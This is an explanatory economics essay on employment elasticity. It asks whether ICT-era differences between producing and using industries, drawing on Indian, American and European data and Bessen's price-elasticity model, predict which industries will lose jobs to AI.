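# Do ICT-era patterns of employment elasticity predict which industries will lose jobs to AI?

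## What employment elasticity measures and how industries were sorted

Employment elasticity is the percentage change in employment that accompanies a one per cent change in an industry's real output. In the 1990s and 2000s, economists compared elasticity across three groups of industries: those that produced information and communication technology (ICT), those that used it heavily, and the rest. One analysis of India found that elasticity was high among producers and fell among heavy users as their use of ICT rose. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now spreading through many of the same industries. If it divides them in the same way, the ICT-era pattern could help predict which will lose jobs.

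### The arithmetic of jobs and output

An industry's employment elasticity is its employment growth over some period divided by the growth of its real output over the same period. Real output usually means value added after inflation, which is what the industry sells minus the materials and services it buys from other industries. *G20 Labour Markets in 2015* (ILO, OECD and World Bank, 2015) uses nearly the same definition and applies it to whole countries as well as to single sectors. Most values lie between zero and one. *GDP-Employment Elasticities across Developing Economies* (Burgi, Hovhannisyan and Mondragon-Velez, 2024) puts the median for developing countries at about 0.40 in manufacturing and 0.55 in services. At the services median, 10 per cent more output comes with about 5.5 per cent more jobs.

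Productivity supplies the rest of the growth. Output equals the number of workers times output per worker:

output = employment × (output / employment)

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. (This is exact in logarithms, and close enough for growth of a few per cent a year.) So:

employment growth = output growth − labour productivity growth

Dividing both sides by output growth gives the form that matters most here:

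employment elasticity = 1 − (labour productivity growth / output growth)

A fall in elasticity by itself slows hiring but does not cut jobs. Suppose an industry's output grows by 6 per cent a year, and a new technology lowers its elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2. Employment growth falls from 3 per cent a year to 1.2 per cent, while productivity growth rises from 3 per cent to 4.8 per cent. An industry that started with 100,000 workers would have about 134,000 after ten years at the old elasticity and about 113,000 at the new one. That is 21,000 fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had, but still 13,000 more than it began with.

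The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

| Output growth (% a year) | Elasticity | Employment growth (% a year) | Productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 7.2 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| −4 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| −4 | 1.3 | −5.2 | 1.2 |

A growing industry loses jobs only when its employment elasticity is negative, which happens when productivity grows faster than output. Burgi and colleagues found negative elasticities in agriculture in more than a third of developing countries, where farm output rose as workers left for other sectors. Likewise, an industry that adopts AI would shed workers while still growing only if its productivity grew faster than its output.

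An elasticity can't be converted into a number of jobs without knowing how fast output is growing. In the advanced G20 economies, according to figures compiled by the ILO, OECD and World Bank, the elasticity rose from 0.35 in 1999–2007 to 0.41 in 2009–14. But employment growth slowed from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent a year because output growth fell from 2.6 to 1.7 per cent. Employment growth can also rise while the elasticity stays the same. If a technology doubles both productivity growth and output growth in an industry, employment there grows twice as fast, but the elasticity does not change.

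The identity holds by definition, whatever caused the growth. The example above assumed that output growth stayed at 6 per cent while productivity growth jumped, and much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is over whether that assumption is reasonable.

### Where the ratio misleads

When output shrinks, a high elasticity means large job losses, as the lower half of the table shows. In the slump of 2007–09, American output fell by 1.5 per cent a year and the elasticity was 1.26, so employment fell faster than output. Spain's elasticity was 1.98. Germany's output fell further, by 2.4 per cent a year, but its elasticity was −0.07, so employment rose slightly. An industry that hires freely in a boom may therefore also cut the most jobs in a slump, and its elasticity during the boom will not show how large those cuts will be. The American figure for 1999–2007 had been only 0.30. This matters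 for ICT producers, and for AI producers after them, because a high elasticity there means job growth only while output grows.

Elasticity is also unreliable when output growth is close to zero, because the ratio then divides by a very small number. If output grows by 0.1 per cent and employment by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is 5. If output falls by 0.1 per cent the next year and employment again grows by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is −5, though nothing important has changed. *On the employment intensity of economic growth in Belgium*, a study of 1960 to 2023 by the Belgian bank KBC, notes that the ratio tends towards infinity as growth approaches zero. It adds that firms often hire and fire with a delay, so a recovery can begin with a negative elasticity. For the same reasons, USAID, the American aid agency, considers year-to-year elasticities of little help for policy. It is safer to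 measure elasticity over five or ten years.

A high employment elasticity means more jobs per point of growth, which helps people who need work, but it can also result from stalled output per worker. KBC estimates that Belgium's elasticity rose from 0.10 in 1960–80 to 0.55 in 2011–23, partly because employment shifted towards services and productivity growth slowed. The usual measure also counts people employed rather than hours worked. Between 2009 and 2014, the European Union lost more than 2.5 million full-time jobs and gained almost 2.1 million part-time ones, according to the ILO, OECD and World Bank. An elasticity based on headcount would not reflect most of that change, while one based on hours would show a clear fall.

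Studies also differ in what they call an elasticity. Some divide one growth rate by the other, as above. Others run a regression on many yearly observations to estimate how much faster employment grows in years, or countries, in which output grows faster. The two results can differ widely. If an industry's employment grows by 3 per cent every year while its output grows by 4 per cent in one year and 8 per cent in the next, the ratio over the whole period is 0.5. The regression slope is zero because employment growth does not vary with output growth, and the regression's constant term absorbs the steady 3 per cent. Only the ratio obeys the identity with productivity. The slope estimates how hiring responds to faster or slower output growth, but Burgi and colleagues note that this estimate is biased because hiring also raises output and because the estimate picks up other influences on employment.

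Burgi and colleagues tested the methods by estimating elasticities from data up to 2011, applying them to actual output growth in 2012–16, and comparing the predicted employment growth with actual employment growth. In services, the simple average of yearly ratios had a mean error of 0.38, against 1.06 for the regression (the errors are relative to actual employment growth). In manufacturing, the results were mixed. The simple average had the smaller mean error, 2.34 against 2.73, but the regression did better on a measure that penalises large errors. The worst method in every sector was to assume that employment grows in proportion to output (an elasticity of one), as many practitioners do when they use input-output tables to predict how many jobs an investment will create. The tests covered three very broad sectors in developing countries, so they give some reason to prefer the simple average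 but less reason to trust any elasticity as a forecast for one narrow industry.

### How economists sorted industries by ICT

The three groups came out of a debate about productivity. American labour productivity outside farming grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 and by 2.5 per cent a year between 1995 and 1999, and economists wanted to know whether computers were responsible for the faster growth. One way to find out was to compare industries with a lot of ICT and industries with little. To do that, they had to decide which industries make ICT and how much ICT the others must have to count as heavy users.

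In 1998, OECD member countries agreed on a definition of the ICT sector based on the standard international industry codes, according to the OECD's *Size of the ICT sector*. A manufacturing industry qualified if its products served to process or communicate information, or if they used electronics to measure physical events or control a physical process. The resulting list, reproduced by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, includes makers of computers, electronic components, television sets, insulated wire and measuring instruments, as well as computer wholesalers. The 2007 list leaves out wire and instruments and names software publishing, computer programming and data hosting. The OECD has since updated its definitions again to fit a newer set of industry codes. Studies of "ICT producers" from different decades may therefore cover somewhat different firms.

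The second decision requires a measure of ICT intensity, and there are at least three: ICT's share of an industry's investment, its share of the capital stock (everything the industry owns and produces with), or its share of capital services. Computers lose value quickly, so to cover their cost a firm must get far more use per dollar from them each year than from a building. To measure capital services, economists therefore weight each kind of capital by its yearly cost, which is roughly the return an investor requires plus the value the asset loses. For example, if a firm has $100 of computers that lose 30 per cent of their value a year and $900 of buildings that lose 3 per cent, and the required return is 5 per cent, the computers provide $35 of services a year and the buildings $72. ICT is then a tenth of the firm's capital stock but about a third of its capital services.

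In *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?* (2001), Stiroh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ranked 57 American industries by information technology's share of capital services and counted the upper half as intensive users. Stiroh preferred this measure because it identifies industries that put a considerable part of their investment into IT and are shifting their resources towards it. Stiroh's companion article, *Investing in Information Technology*, used IT's share of the capital stock instead, with the median at 3.8 per cent in 1995. It separated out two producing industries (the ones that make computers, semiconductors and communication equipment) and divided the rest into 26 intensive users and 29 others. After 1995 average productivity growth rose by 3.7 percentage points among the producers, 2.0 points among the intensive users and only 0.4 points among the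 others, so the grouping evidently captured a real difference in productivity growth. By the identity, the users' elasticity would have fallen if their output growth had stayed the same, but these were boom years and there is no reason to think it did.

The median is a convenient cutoff with no deeper justification. It classes half of all industries as "intensive" however much ICT the economy contains, and it ignores how far each industry is from the cutoff. In 1999 ICT's share of the capital stock ranged from 0.4 per cent on farms to 23.5 per cent in legal services and 38.6 per cent in telephone and telegraph companies. An industry just above the 3.8 per cent cutoff went into the same group as legal services.

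Europe had no comparable ranking, because hardly any country there had data on ICT capital services by industry. Van Ark, Inklaar and McGuckin (2002), in *Changing Gear*, a study of 52 industries in 16 OECD countries, got round this by applying the American ranking everywhere. They reasoned that American industries showed where ICT could be put to good use, and that one could then see how far other countries had taken the opportunity. Their grouping looks like this, with each group's share of GDP in 2000:

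| Group | Typical industries | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT-producing | Computers, semiconductors, communication equipment, telecommunications, computer services | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| ICT-using | Wholesale and retail trade, banking, insurance, professional business services, printing and publishing, machinery, aircraft | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Non-ICT | Agriculture, construction, food, chemicals, motor vehicles, hotels and restaurants, transport, public administration, education, health | 67.1% | 62.1% |

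"Non-ICT" is shorthand for less intensive use, since almost no industry does without ICT altogether.

Van Ark and colleagues checked whether the American ranking could reasonably be applied to Europe by comparing it with what data they could find on IT's share of equipment investment in four European countries. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two countries order their industries identically, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the United States was 0.85 for Britain, about two thirds for Germany and the Netherlands, and only 0.35 for France. Between France and Germany it was just 0.12. The American ranking is therefore a fair approximation for most of these countries but a weak one for France.

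Several placements were matters of judgement. Education and health ranked above Stiroh's median because they used little capital and ICT made up a large share of it. Van Ark and colleagues still moved both out of the ICT-using group, on the grounds that nearly all of their value added consists of pay and their ICT capital was small relative to their output. They put all of transport in the non-ICT group, although American air transport was above the median. Retail trade counted as an intensive ICT user when measured by capital services, but would not have if measured by ICT's share of the capital stock.

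These details matter more for a study of jobs than for a study of productivity. In their productivity study, van Ark and colleagues report that the treatment of education and health did not alter their main conclusions. But schools and hospitals are among the largest employers in any rich country, so their employment record strongly affects the results for whichever group includes them. Their output is also hard to measure. In many services, statisticians still estimate output partly from labour costs, so measured output rises with employment and the elasticity is close to one almost automatically. Computers pose a different measurement problem, because adjusting their prices for better quality raises the recorded output and productivity of the industry that makes them.

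### Carrying the groups over to AI

Economists call a technology general-purpose if industries across the economy use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those industries. ICT is a standard example. The case for expecting AI to repeat the ICT pattern starts from the idea that AI is also general-purpose.

The natural counterparts to the old groups are AI-producing industries, which supply AI, and AI-adopting industries, which use it to produce something else. The producers include model developers, software and cloud firms, makers of chips and servers, and data-centre builders. The adopters include banks that screen loan applications with AI and hospitals that use it to read scans. Official statistics do not separate the two groups. On the OECD's 2007 list, most AI producers would come under headings such as electronic components, computer programming or data hosting,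 so they belong to the old ICT-producing group. Data-centre builders, however, come under construction, which van Ark and colleagues classed as non-ICT.

The software industry both produces and uses AI. A software company may sell AI products while its own programmers use AI to write them. Demand for the products adds to its workforce, while higher output per programmer reduces the number of programmers it needs, so a single employment figure for the industry combines both effects. The same overlap existed in the ICT era. Telephone companies, which the OECD list counts as producers, had the largest ICT share of any American industry in Stiroh's figures. Van Ark and colleagues removed producers from the using group, which kept the categories from overlapping but left no way to see how ICT affected the people who made it. The equivalent question about AI is one of the main ones in dispute.

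Applying the ICT-era approach to AI also requires a measure to replace ICT intensity. Studies commonly use AI exposure, the share of an occupation's or industry's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If half of an insurer's staff work in occupations where AI could help with 60 per cent of tasks, and the other half in occupations where the figure is 10 per cent, the insurer's exposure is 35 per cent. Unlike ICT intensity, which measured equipment that firms had already bought, exposure measures what AI could do, so an industry can score high before it has bought any. Exposure also does not measure job losses, because an employer may want either fewer or more people to do a task that AI speeds up.

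## The view that producers gain jobs and adopters lose them

The simplest prediction is that AI will repeat the ICT pattern. Industries that supply AI would hire almost as fast as they grow, while industries that buy it would need fewer new workers for each extra unit of output. The closest thing to direct evidence of this split in the ICT era is the Indian result already mentioned, from Kumar and Kumar's *ICT and Employment in India* (2022), which compares 2000–05 with 2005–10.

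### The Indian figures

The study covers India's organised sector, meaning larger, registered businesses. In manufacturing, this sector consists of factories with at least 10 workers, or 20 if they use no power, according to the Central Statistics Office's *ICT Sector Statistics in India* (2010). The detailed estimates come from an earlier working paper of the same title by Kumar (2017), one of the study's two authors. It sorts 89 industries into 9 ICT producers, 39 ICT users and 41 others, following the American grouping that van Ark and colleagues extended to 16 OECD countries. ICT intensity is ICT investment as a percentage of non-ICT investment, so a value of 8 means 8 rupees of ICT investment for every 100 rupees of other investment.

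Each cell gives the figure for 2000–05 and then for 2005–10 ("manufacturing" includes mining, utilities and construction):

| Group | Employment growth (% a year) | Output growth (% a year) | Elasticity | ICT intensity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT-producing manufacturing | 1.9 → 4.9 | 9.3 → 15.6 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 2.6 → 5.5 |
| ICT-producing services | 40.6 → 19.0 | 34.7 → 21.5 | 1.17 → 0.88 | 2.0 → 12.3 |
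| **All ICT-producing** | 9.4 → 13.3 | 30.7 → 17.8 | 0.31 → 0.75 | 2.2 → 11.6 |
| ICT-using manufacturing | 3.0 → 3.3 | 8.4 → 14.0 | 0.36 → 0.23 | 1.9 → 3.3 |
| ICT-using services | 3.7 → 3.3 | 10.4 → 12.7 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 3.9 → 6.7 |
| **All ICT-using** | 3.3 → 3.1 | 12.0 → 13.8 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 3.3 → 5.0 |
| Non-ICT manufacturing | 4.1 → 4.8 | 6.9 → 8.4 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.2 → 0.7 |
| Non-ICT services | 4.4 → 4.6 | 15.1 → 16.5 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.2 → 0.7 |
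| **All non-ICT** | 3.9 → 4.2 | 8.4 → 10.9 | 0.47 → 0.38 | 0.2 → 0.7 |
| **All industries** | 2.6 → 3.8 | 10.2 → 12.9 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 2.0 → 8.1 |

Much of this evidence supports the view. In software and telecommunications, the two ICT-producing services, jobs grew roughly in step with output for ten years. Among ICT users, elasticity fell by 0.13 in manufacturing and 0.10 in services, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 in the corresponding non-ICT industries.

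Elasticity fell in all four of the ICT-using services in which ICT intensity rose most: general retailing; architecture and engineering; advertising; and a group made up of law, accounting and management consulting. In the last group, ICT intensity rose from 9 to 30 per cent. Employment there had grown by 11 per cent a year in 2000–05, but in 2005–10 it shrank by 1.5 per cent a year while output grew by 9.4 per cent. This is what the view predicts for an adopter. Across all 20 ICT-using services, however, elasticity fell in 11 and rose in 9.

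Law and accounting lost jobs outright, but they were an exception. Employment among ICT users as a whole kept growing by about 3 per cent a year, or about 16 per cent over five years. In ICT-using manufacturing, employment growth rose slightly, and elasticity fell only because output growth rose much more. The Indian evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that adopters lose jobs, though it does support the claim that their hiring slows relative to output.

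### New products and cheaper processes

Kumar attributes the split to the difference between product innovation and process innovation. A product innovation is a new or better thing to sell, while a process innovation is a new way of making something a firm already sells. A payroll program can be both, a product for the company that writes it and a process for the factory that buys it. Each new customer brings the software company revenue and needs installers and support staff, while the factory can now pay the same workforce with fewer clerks.

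In the identity that links employment elasticity to productivity, a product innovation mainly raises output growth and a process innovation mainly raises productivity growth. A software firm whose output grows by 20 per cent a year and productivity by 2 per cent has an elasticity of 0.9. If a factory's output grows by 5 per cent a year and programs like the payroll one raise its productivity growth from 2 to 4 per cent, its elasticity falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

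The claim that producers gain jobs is the stronger part of this argument, because new sales require new staff almost at once, provided that customers keep buying. For adopters, Kumar describes the effect on jobs as indirect, often slow, and either positive or negative. Adopters need less labour for each unit of output, but lower costs can also lead to lower prices, higher sales and more hiring. Economists call such offsets compensation mechanisms. Anyone who expects adopters to lose jobs must assume that these offsets are too weak or come too late to make up for the labour saved.

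Whether adopters lose jobs also depends on why they buy the technology. *Embodied and disembodied technological change* (Dosi, Piva and colleagues, 2019) separates upstream industries from the downstream industries they supply. Upstream, new knowledge that is not built into any particular machine raises employment, which fits the view that producers gain jobs. Downstream, investment that expands capacity also adds jobs, while replacing obsolete equipment tends to cut them, though the evidence for those cuts is statistically weaker. An insurer that adopts AI to enter new markets may therefore hire.

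### What two periods can and cannot show

Kumar and Kumar also report that elasticity rose with ICT intensity in non-ICT industries and that it rose for the country as a whole, two results that fit the view badly.

If ICT lowers elasticity wherever firms use it to save labour, elasticity should have fallen at least slightly in non-ICT industries, where ICT intensity had roughly tripled. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that intensity was still below 1 per cent, too little to affect hiring. But if something other than ICT moved elasticity in these industries, it could also have moved elasticity among ICT users. The 2017 estimates instead show elasticity in the non-ICT group falling from 0.47 to 0.38, a larger fall than among ICT users as a whole, although the separate figures for manufacturing and services fit the view better.

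The rise in the national elasticity from 0.25 to 0.29 in the 2017 version may be an artefact. Total employment reportedly grew by 2.6 per cent a year in 2000–05, but employment in each of the three industry groups grew by at least 3.3 per cent. If the three groups make up the total, it must also have grown by at least 3.3 per cent, so the elasticity for 2000–05 was at least 0.33 and the national figure fell afterwards. Building construction also appears among both the ICT users and the non-ICT industries, with the same ICT intensity but with employment growth of 23 per cent a year in one list and 7 per cent in the other.

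The producers' elasticity rose from 0.31 to 0.75 in the table, even though elasticity fell in ICT-producing services. A change in the mix of industries probably explains the rise. Judging from the growth rates, these services employed about a tenth of the producers' workers in 2000 but more than a third by 2005, so their rapid hiring counted for much more in the later period. If ICT-producing manufacturing and services had each repeated their 2000–05 growth rates, the group's elasticity would still have risen to about 0.7. The increase is therefore poor evidence that more ICT made producers hire more per unit of output.

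The producers' high elasticity also comes almost entirely from service industries. Makers of computers, components and communication equipment had an elasticity of 0.20 in the first period and 0.31 in the second, well below that of non-ICT manufacturing in both.

Even with perfect data, comparing two periods without a control group could not isolate the effect of ICT. The comparison can show that elasticity changed and rule out a collapse in employment among users, but many other things changed in India during those years. Output growth sped up in most industries. The government removed import duties on computers and electronics, which made equipment cheaper for Indian firms but exposed Indian hardware makers to foreign competition, as Kulkarni (2013) describes in *ICT Services and Price-Responsiveness of Indian Industry*. The later period also includes the world recession of 2008–09. A control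 group would consist of similar industries that faced all of this without adopting much ICT. The non-ICT group is a weak substitute because dairies, railways and chemical plants differ from advertising agencies and publishers in many ways besides their computers. Kumar acknowledges that measuring the jobs gained or lost because of ICT was beyond the scope of the paper.

Another Indian study, Danta and Rath (2025), used data on individual manufacturing firms and found that higher spending on ICT went with faster employment growth, though the effect varied with how technology-intensive the firm was. This is evidence against the idea that adopters in Indian manufacturing were cutting staff. It is still consistent with a falling elasticity, because firms that invest in ICT may raise output even faster than employment. These firms may also take business from rivals that then shrink, so employment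 in the industry as a whole may not rise.

*Information and Communication Technology and Economic Growth in India* found better productivity growth in market services that used ICT, while manufacturing lagged well behind. Yet in Kumar's figures, elasticity fell more in ICT-using manufacturing. If ICT did little for productivity there, something else must have caused much of that fall.

### How much of the boom came from abroad

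Direct employment in India's IT industry grew by about 20 per cent a year, from 430,000 in 2001 to 2.3 million in 2010, according to figures that the industry association Nasscom gave to the Deccan Herald. The Central Statistics Office reported that exports of IT and outsourced business services rose from $17.7 billion in 2004–05 to $46.3 billion in 2008–09. The industry kept hiring through the recession. A government answer in the Parliament of India put employment at 1.62 million in 2006–07 and 2.30 million in 2009–10.

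Official surveys cited by The Hindu show that employment in computer-related work tripled between 1999–2000 and 2004–05, growing by about 25 per cent a year. Kulkarni puts the industry's real output growth at 25.4 per cent a year from 1999–2000 to 2007–08. Although the periods differ, the two rates suggest an elasticity of roughly one, which agrees with Kumar's finding that it was high. But the work occupied only 0.2 per cent of India's workforce in 2004–05, according to The Hindu, so even a high elasticity created few jobs by national standards.

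Most of the demand for this work was foreign. Roy and Chakraborty (2012), in *Growth of Information Sector in Indian Economy During the Reform Period*, attributed about three quarters of the growth in output of computer and related activities between 1993–94 and 2003–04 to exports. They used input-output tables, which record what each industry sells to other industries and to final buyers. Nasscom estimated that 922,000 of the 1.3 million workers in software and services worked for export in March 2006, IT World Canada reported.

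Telecommunications output grew just as fast, by 25.7 per cent a year in Kulkarni's figures, but exports contributed almost nothing to that growth. Prices lagged well behind general inflation as companies competed for a huge home market. Kumar also finds a high elasticity in this industry, 0.97 in 2000–05 and 0.79 in 2005–10. So an ICT-producing industry could have a high elasticity without relying on foreign customers.

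Foreign demand explains the size of the software boom better than it explains the elasticity. Exports raised output growth, and with it the number of jobs. But the elasticity could stay near one only if output per worker grew slowly, and the nature of the work helps explain why it did. Roy and Chakraborty, who put the price of Indian IT services at a tenth of the price elsewhere, describe Indian firms that began by lending programmers to clients abroad. A company that sells programmers' time, unlike one that sells copies of a finished program, has to hire more programmers to sell more.

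That difference limits what we can infer about AI producers from India's experience. A model developer can serve a million more users by adding computers and few extra staff. Also, not every country can have an IT boom based on exports, because one country's exports are another's imports. Some of the work that went to India would otherwise have employed people in the clients' own countries.

### The prediction for AI

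If this view holds for AI, employment in AI-producing industries, from model developers to data-centre builders, should grow nearly as fast as output for as long as demand for AI keeps rising. The Indian record suggests this is most likely in firms that sell labour-intensive services, such as installing AI systems and adapting them to a client's business, and least likely in hardware makers.

Among industries that adopt AI, employment elasticity should fall most where firms use AI most heavily to produce what they already sell. Likely examples are banking, insurance, law, accounting, advertising, publishing and retail head offices. Industries that use little AI, such as construction outside data centres, restaurants and personal care, should not see a comparable fall.

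Adopters lose jobs only if their productivity grows faster than their output. Productivity among India's ICT users grew by more than 10 per cent a year in 2005–10, but they still added jobs because their output grew by almost 14 per cent a year. Most industries in rich countries grow slowly, so adopters there are more likely to cut jobs than India's were, even if AI raises productivity by much less.

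Three observations would count against the view:

- Over five years or more of strong output growth, AI producers' elasticity is no higher than that of other industries, or their employment falls.
- Elasticity falls no further in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that use little of it.
- Elasticity rises in the heaviest adopters, even where they use AI mainly to save labour.

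*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from AI show up before job creation does, so a fall in adopters' elasticity in the first year or two would be weak support for the view that adopters lose jobs. A fair test needs several years of data and has to measure firms' actual use of AI instead of their exposure to it.

Adopters can also use AI to create new products. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites evidence that firms investing in AI grow faster through product innovation, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. Under this view, elasticity should not fall at such firms. Researchers would have to decide which adopters are using AI for new products before looking at the employment figures. Otherwise, a defender of the view could explain away any adopter that kept hiring by calling it a product innovator.

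## The view that demand decides whether adopting industries lose jobs

India's heavy ICT users kept hiring because their output grew faster than their productivity. The prediction that adopters will lose jobs assumes that lower prices will not raise sales enough to offset the labour saved. A second view is that whether they do depends on how strongly each industry's customers respond to lower prices. If so, heavy use of a technology is not enough to predict whether an industry will shed workers.

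### The condition for gaining jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition from a very simple model. Wages are an industry's only cost, and competition keeps the price equal to that cost. If each worker produces A units and earns a wage w, the price is:

p = w / A

When A rises by 1 per cent and the wage stays the same, the price falls by about 1 per cent. (Wages and prices here are relative to those in the rest of the economy, so general inflation makes no difference.) How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, written η: the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If η is constant:

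output growth = η × labour productivity growth

Employment growth is output growth minus productivity growth, so:

employment growth = (η − 1) × labour productivity growth

Dividing employment growth by output growth gives:

employment elasticity = (η − 1) / η = 1 − 1/η

With productivity growing by 3 per cent a year, the results are:

| Price elasticity of demand (η) | Price (% a year) | Output (% a year) | Employment (% a year) | Employment elasticity |
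|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

An industry that started with 100,000 workers would have about 134,000 after ten years if η were 2, and about 86,000 if it were 0.5.

Since wages are the only cost, the industry's revenue equals its wage bill, and its employment equals its revenue divided by the wage. The industry therefore gains jobs if customers spend more in total on its product after the price falls, and loses jobs if they spend less.

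The pace of technical progress does not appear in the formula for employment elasticity. If AI doubled productivity growth, an industry with an η of 2 would add jobs twice as fast and one with an η of 0.5 would lose them twice as fast.

### Profits, other costs and rising incomes

Real industries differ from the model in several ways, and the first two make job losses more likely. The first is weak competition, which may let firms keep part of the cost saving as profit. If only a fraction s of the productivity gain reaches the price, employment growth is (sη − 1) times productivity growth, so the industry gains jobs only if η exceeds 1/s. If firms pass on half of the gain, for example, η must be 2 just to keep employment level. This effect occurs only when profit margins widen. A firm with a high but constant margin, such as one that always charges 20 per cent above cost, still cuts its price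 in proportion when its costs fall.

*ICTs and Jobs*, a study for the OECD by Spiezia, Polder and Presidente (2016), explains that retained profits can still create jobs. Firms may reinvest the profits, which brings work to equipment makers, or pay them out to shareholders and employees, who spend them. But most of those jobs will be in other industries.

Wages are also only part of an industry's costs. If they make up half, a 10 per cent saving in labour per unit lowers unit cost by 5 per cent, and by less once the firm has paid for the technology. The break-even η is then at least 2, even under perfect competition. But Bessen notes that technology can also attract customers without a fall in price, by improving a product's quality or speeding up its delivery.

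Demand also grows as customers become richer and more numerous. If g is the rate at which sales would grow at an unchanged price, then:

output growth = g + η × labour productivity growth

employment growth = g + (η − 1) × labour productivity growth

The table shows what happens when productivity growth speeds up in two industries where g is 3 per cent a year:

| η | Productivity growth (% a year) | Output growth (% a year) | Employment growth (% a year) | Employment elasticity |
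|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | −1 | −0.14 |

Employment elasticity falls in both industries, although faster productivity growth adds jobs in one and cuts them in the other. This weakens the Indian evidence that adopters lose jobs, because we would expect elasticity to fall among heavy ICT users whether ICT was cutting jobs or creating them. ICT could have created jobs in India's ICT-using manufacturing, where hiring sped up slightly while the elasticity fell.

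With an η of 0.5, the industry in the table adds jobs until productivity growth reaches 6 per cent a year. In general the threshold is g / (1 − η). If g were only 1 per cent, as it might be for a mature industry in a rich country, job losses would begin once productivity growth passed 2 per cent.

### Why textile, steel and car jobs rose and then fell

A manufacturing industry can meet the condition in one period and not in another. In 1958, American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the primary steel industry employed more than 500,000. By 2011, those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Yet both industries, like car-making, had earlier added jobs for decades while their productivity rose quickly. In cotton textiles, labour productivity grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold,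 so making the extra cloth would have taken roughly three times as many workers.

Economists have usually explained the decline of manufacturing employment by saying either that productivity grew faster there than in services or that people spent a smaller share of their income on necessities as they grew richer. Bessen argues that neither explains why manufacturing employment rose earlier. Productivity in nineteenth-century textiles and steel grew by about 3 per cent a year, faster than the 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in American grain farming, yet the share of workers in farming fell while mills and steelworks hired. And if cloth is by nature a necessity, the second explanation doesn't easily account for why demand for it soared as incomes rose in the nineteenth century.

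Bessen's explanation is that η falls as a product becomes cheaper. The idea goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value some uses of a good more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but will buy cloth curtains only when cloth is cheap. A price cut therefore adds many new uses when the price is high, but few when it is already low because most uses are already affordable.

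A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 possible uses for a roll of cloth, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100. At a price of $80, customers buy 20 rolls. If productivity gains cut the price by a tenth, to $72, they buy 28. Total spending rises from $1,600 to $2,016, so employment grows by 26 per cent. If the price starts at $20 instead, customers buy 80 rolls, and a cut of a tenth, to $18, raises sales only to 82. Spending falls from $1,600 to $1,476, and employment falls by 8 per cent. Bessen proves that demand passes from elastic to inelastic in this way under several common distributions of values, including the normal and the lognormal.

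The timing of growth in the three industries supports the emphasis on prices. Cotton consumption began to grow rapidly after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process was introduced in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold and the real price of cloth fell to about a thousandth of its former level. According to Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of research, Bessen's estimates of η for the three industries fall from between 2.13 and 6.77 at the start to between 0.02 and 0.16 at the end.

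The model reproduces the rise and fall of employment in all three industries fairly well, with labour productivity as its only changing input. However, Bessen fitted the demand curves to the same history that they explain, so the fit is not an independent test. The model also leaves out trade, although imports took some of the jobs, especially after the mid-1990s. It assumes that no close substitute for the product became much cheaper over the period.

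On this account, whether an industry that adopts AI loses jobs depends on how much demand it has yet to meet. Bessen (2019) concludes in *Automation and Jobs* that today's technologies may cause some industries to decline and others to grow. Legal advice could resemble cloth in 1814 if many people who need a lawyer cannot afford one. Payroll processing probably resembles cloth in 1990, because a company has only so many people to pay, however little each payslip costs. Employment could therefore grow in legal advice and shrink in payroll processing, even if both used AI equally heavily.

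Such a forecast requires knowing η at the prices AI will bring about, but past sales reveal it only at past prices. If η falls as prices fall, an industry that has so far gained jobs from cheaper technology may lose jobs as AI lowers prices further. The model also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them entirely. Bessen considers complete replacement rare, but if AI could do all the work in an industry, higher sales would create no jobs there, whatever the value of η.

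### What happened in industries that adopted ICT

Cash machines, for example, had different results in different countries. They took over part of tellers' work but also made bank branches cheaper to run. Between 1994 and 2004, the numbers of machines and tellers rose together in some countries but not in others, according to data that Spiezia and colleagues compiled.

The most direct comparison of whole industries is *The Employment Effects of the ‘New Economy’* (van Ark, Inklaar and colleagues, 2003), which examines employment and productivity growth in each of the three groups of industries in the European Union and the United States. During the 1990s, the relationship between employment growth and productivity growth turned positive in many industries, particularly among ICT producers and in ICT-using services. The negative relationship was much more prominent in manufacturing than in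 services. Productivity growth also reduced employment considerably more in Europe than in the United States.

The result for ICT-using services is some evidence against the view that adopters lose jobs, because that view implies losses in these industries. A positive relationship between productivity growth and employment growth means that each extra point of productivity growth came with more than one extra point of output growth, as it would if η were above one. But a boom could produce the same relationship without lower prices, by raising sales and keeping staff busier. Comparing growth rates cannot separate these explanations or show why Europe differed. One possibility is that competition was weaker there, so less of the saving reached customers.

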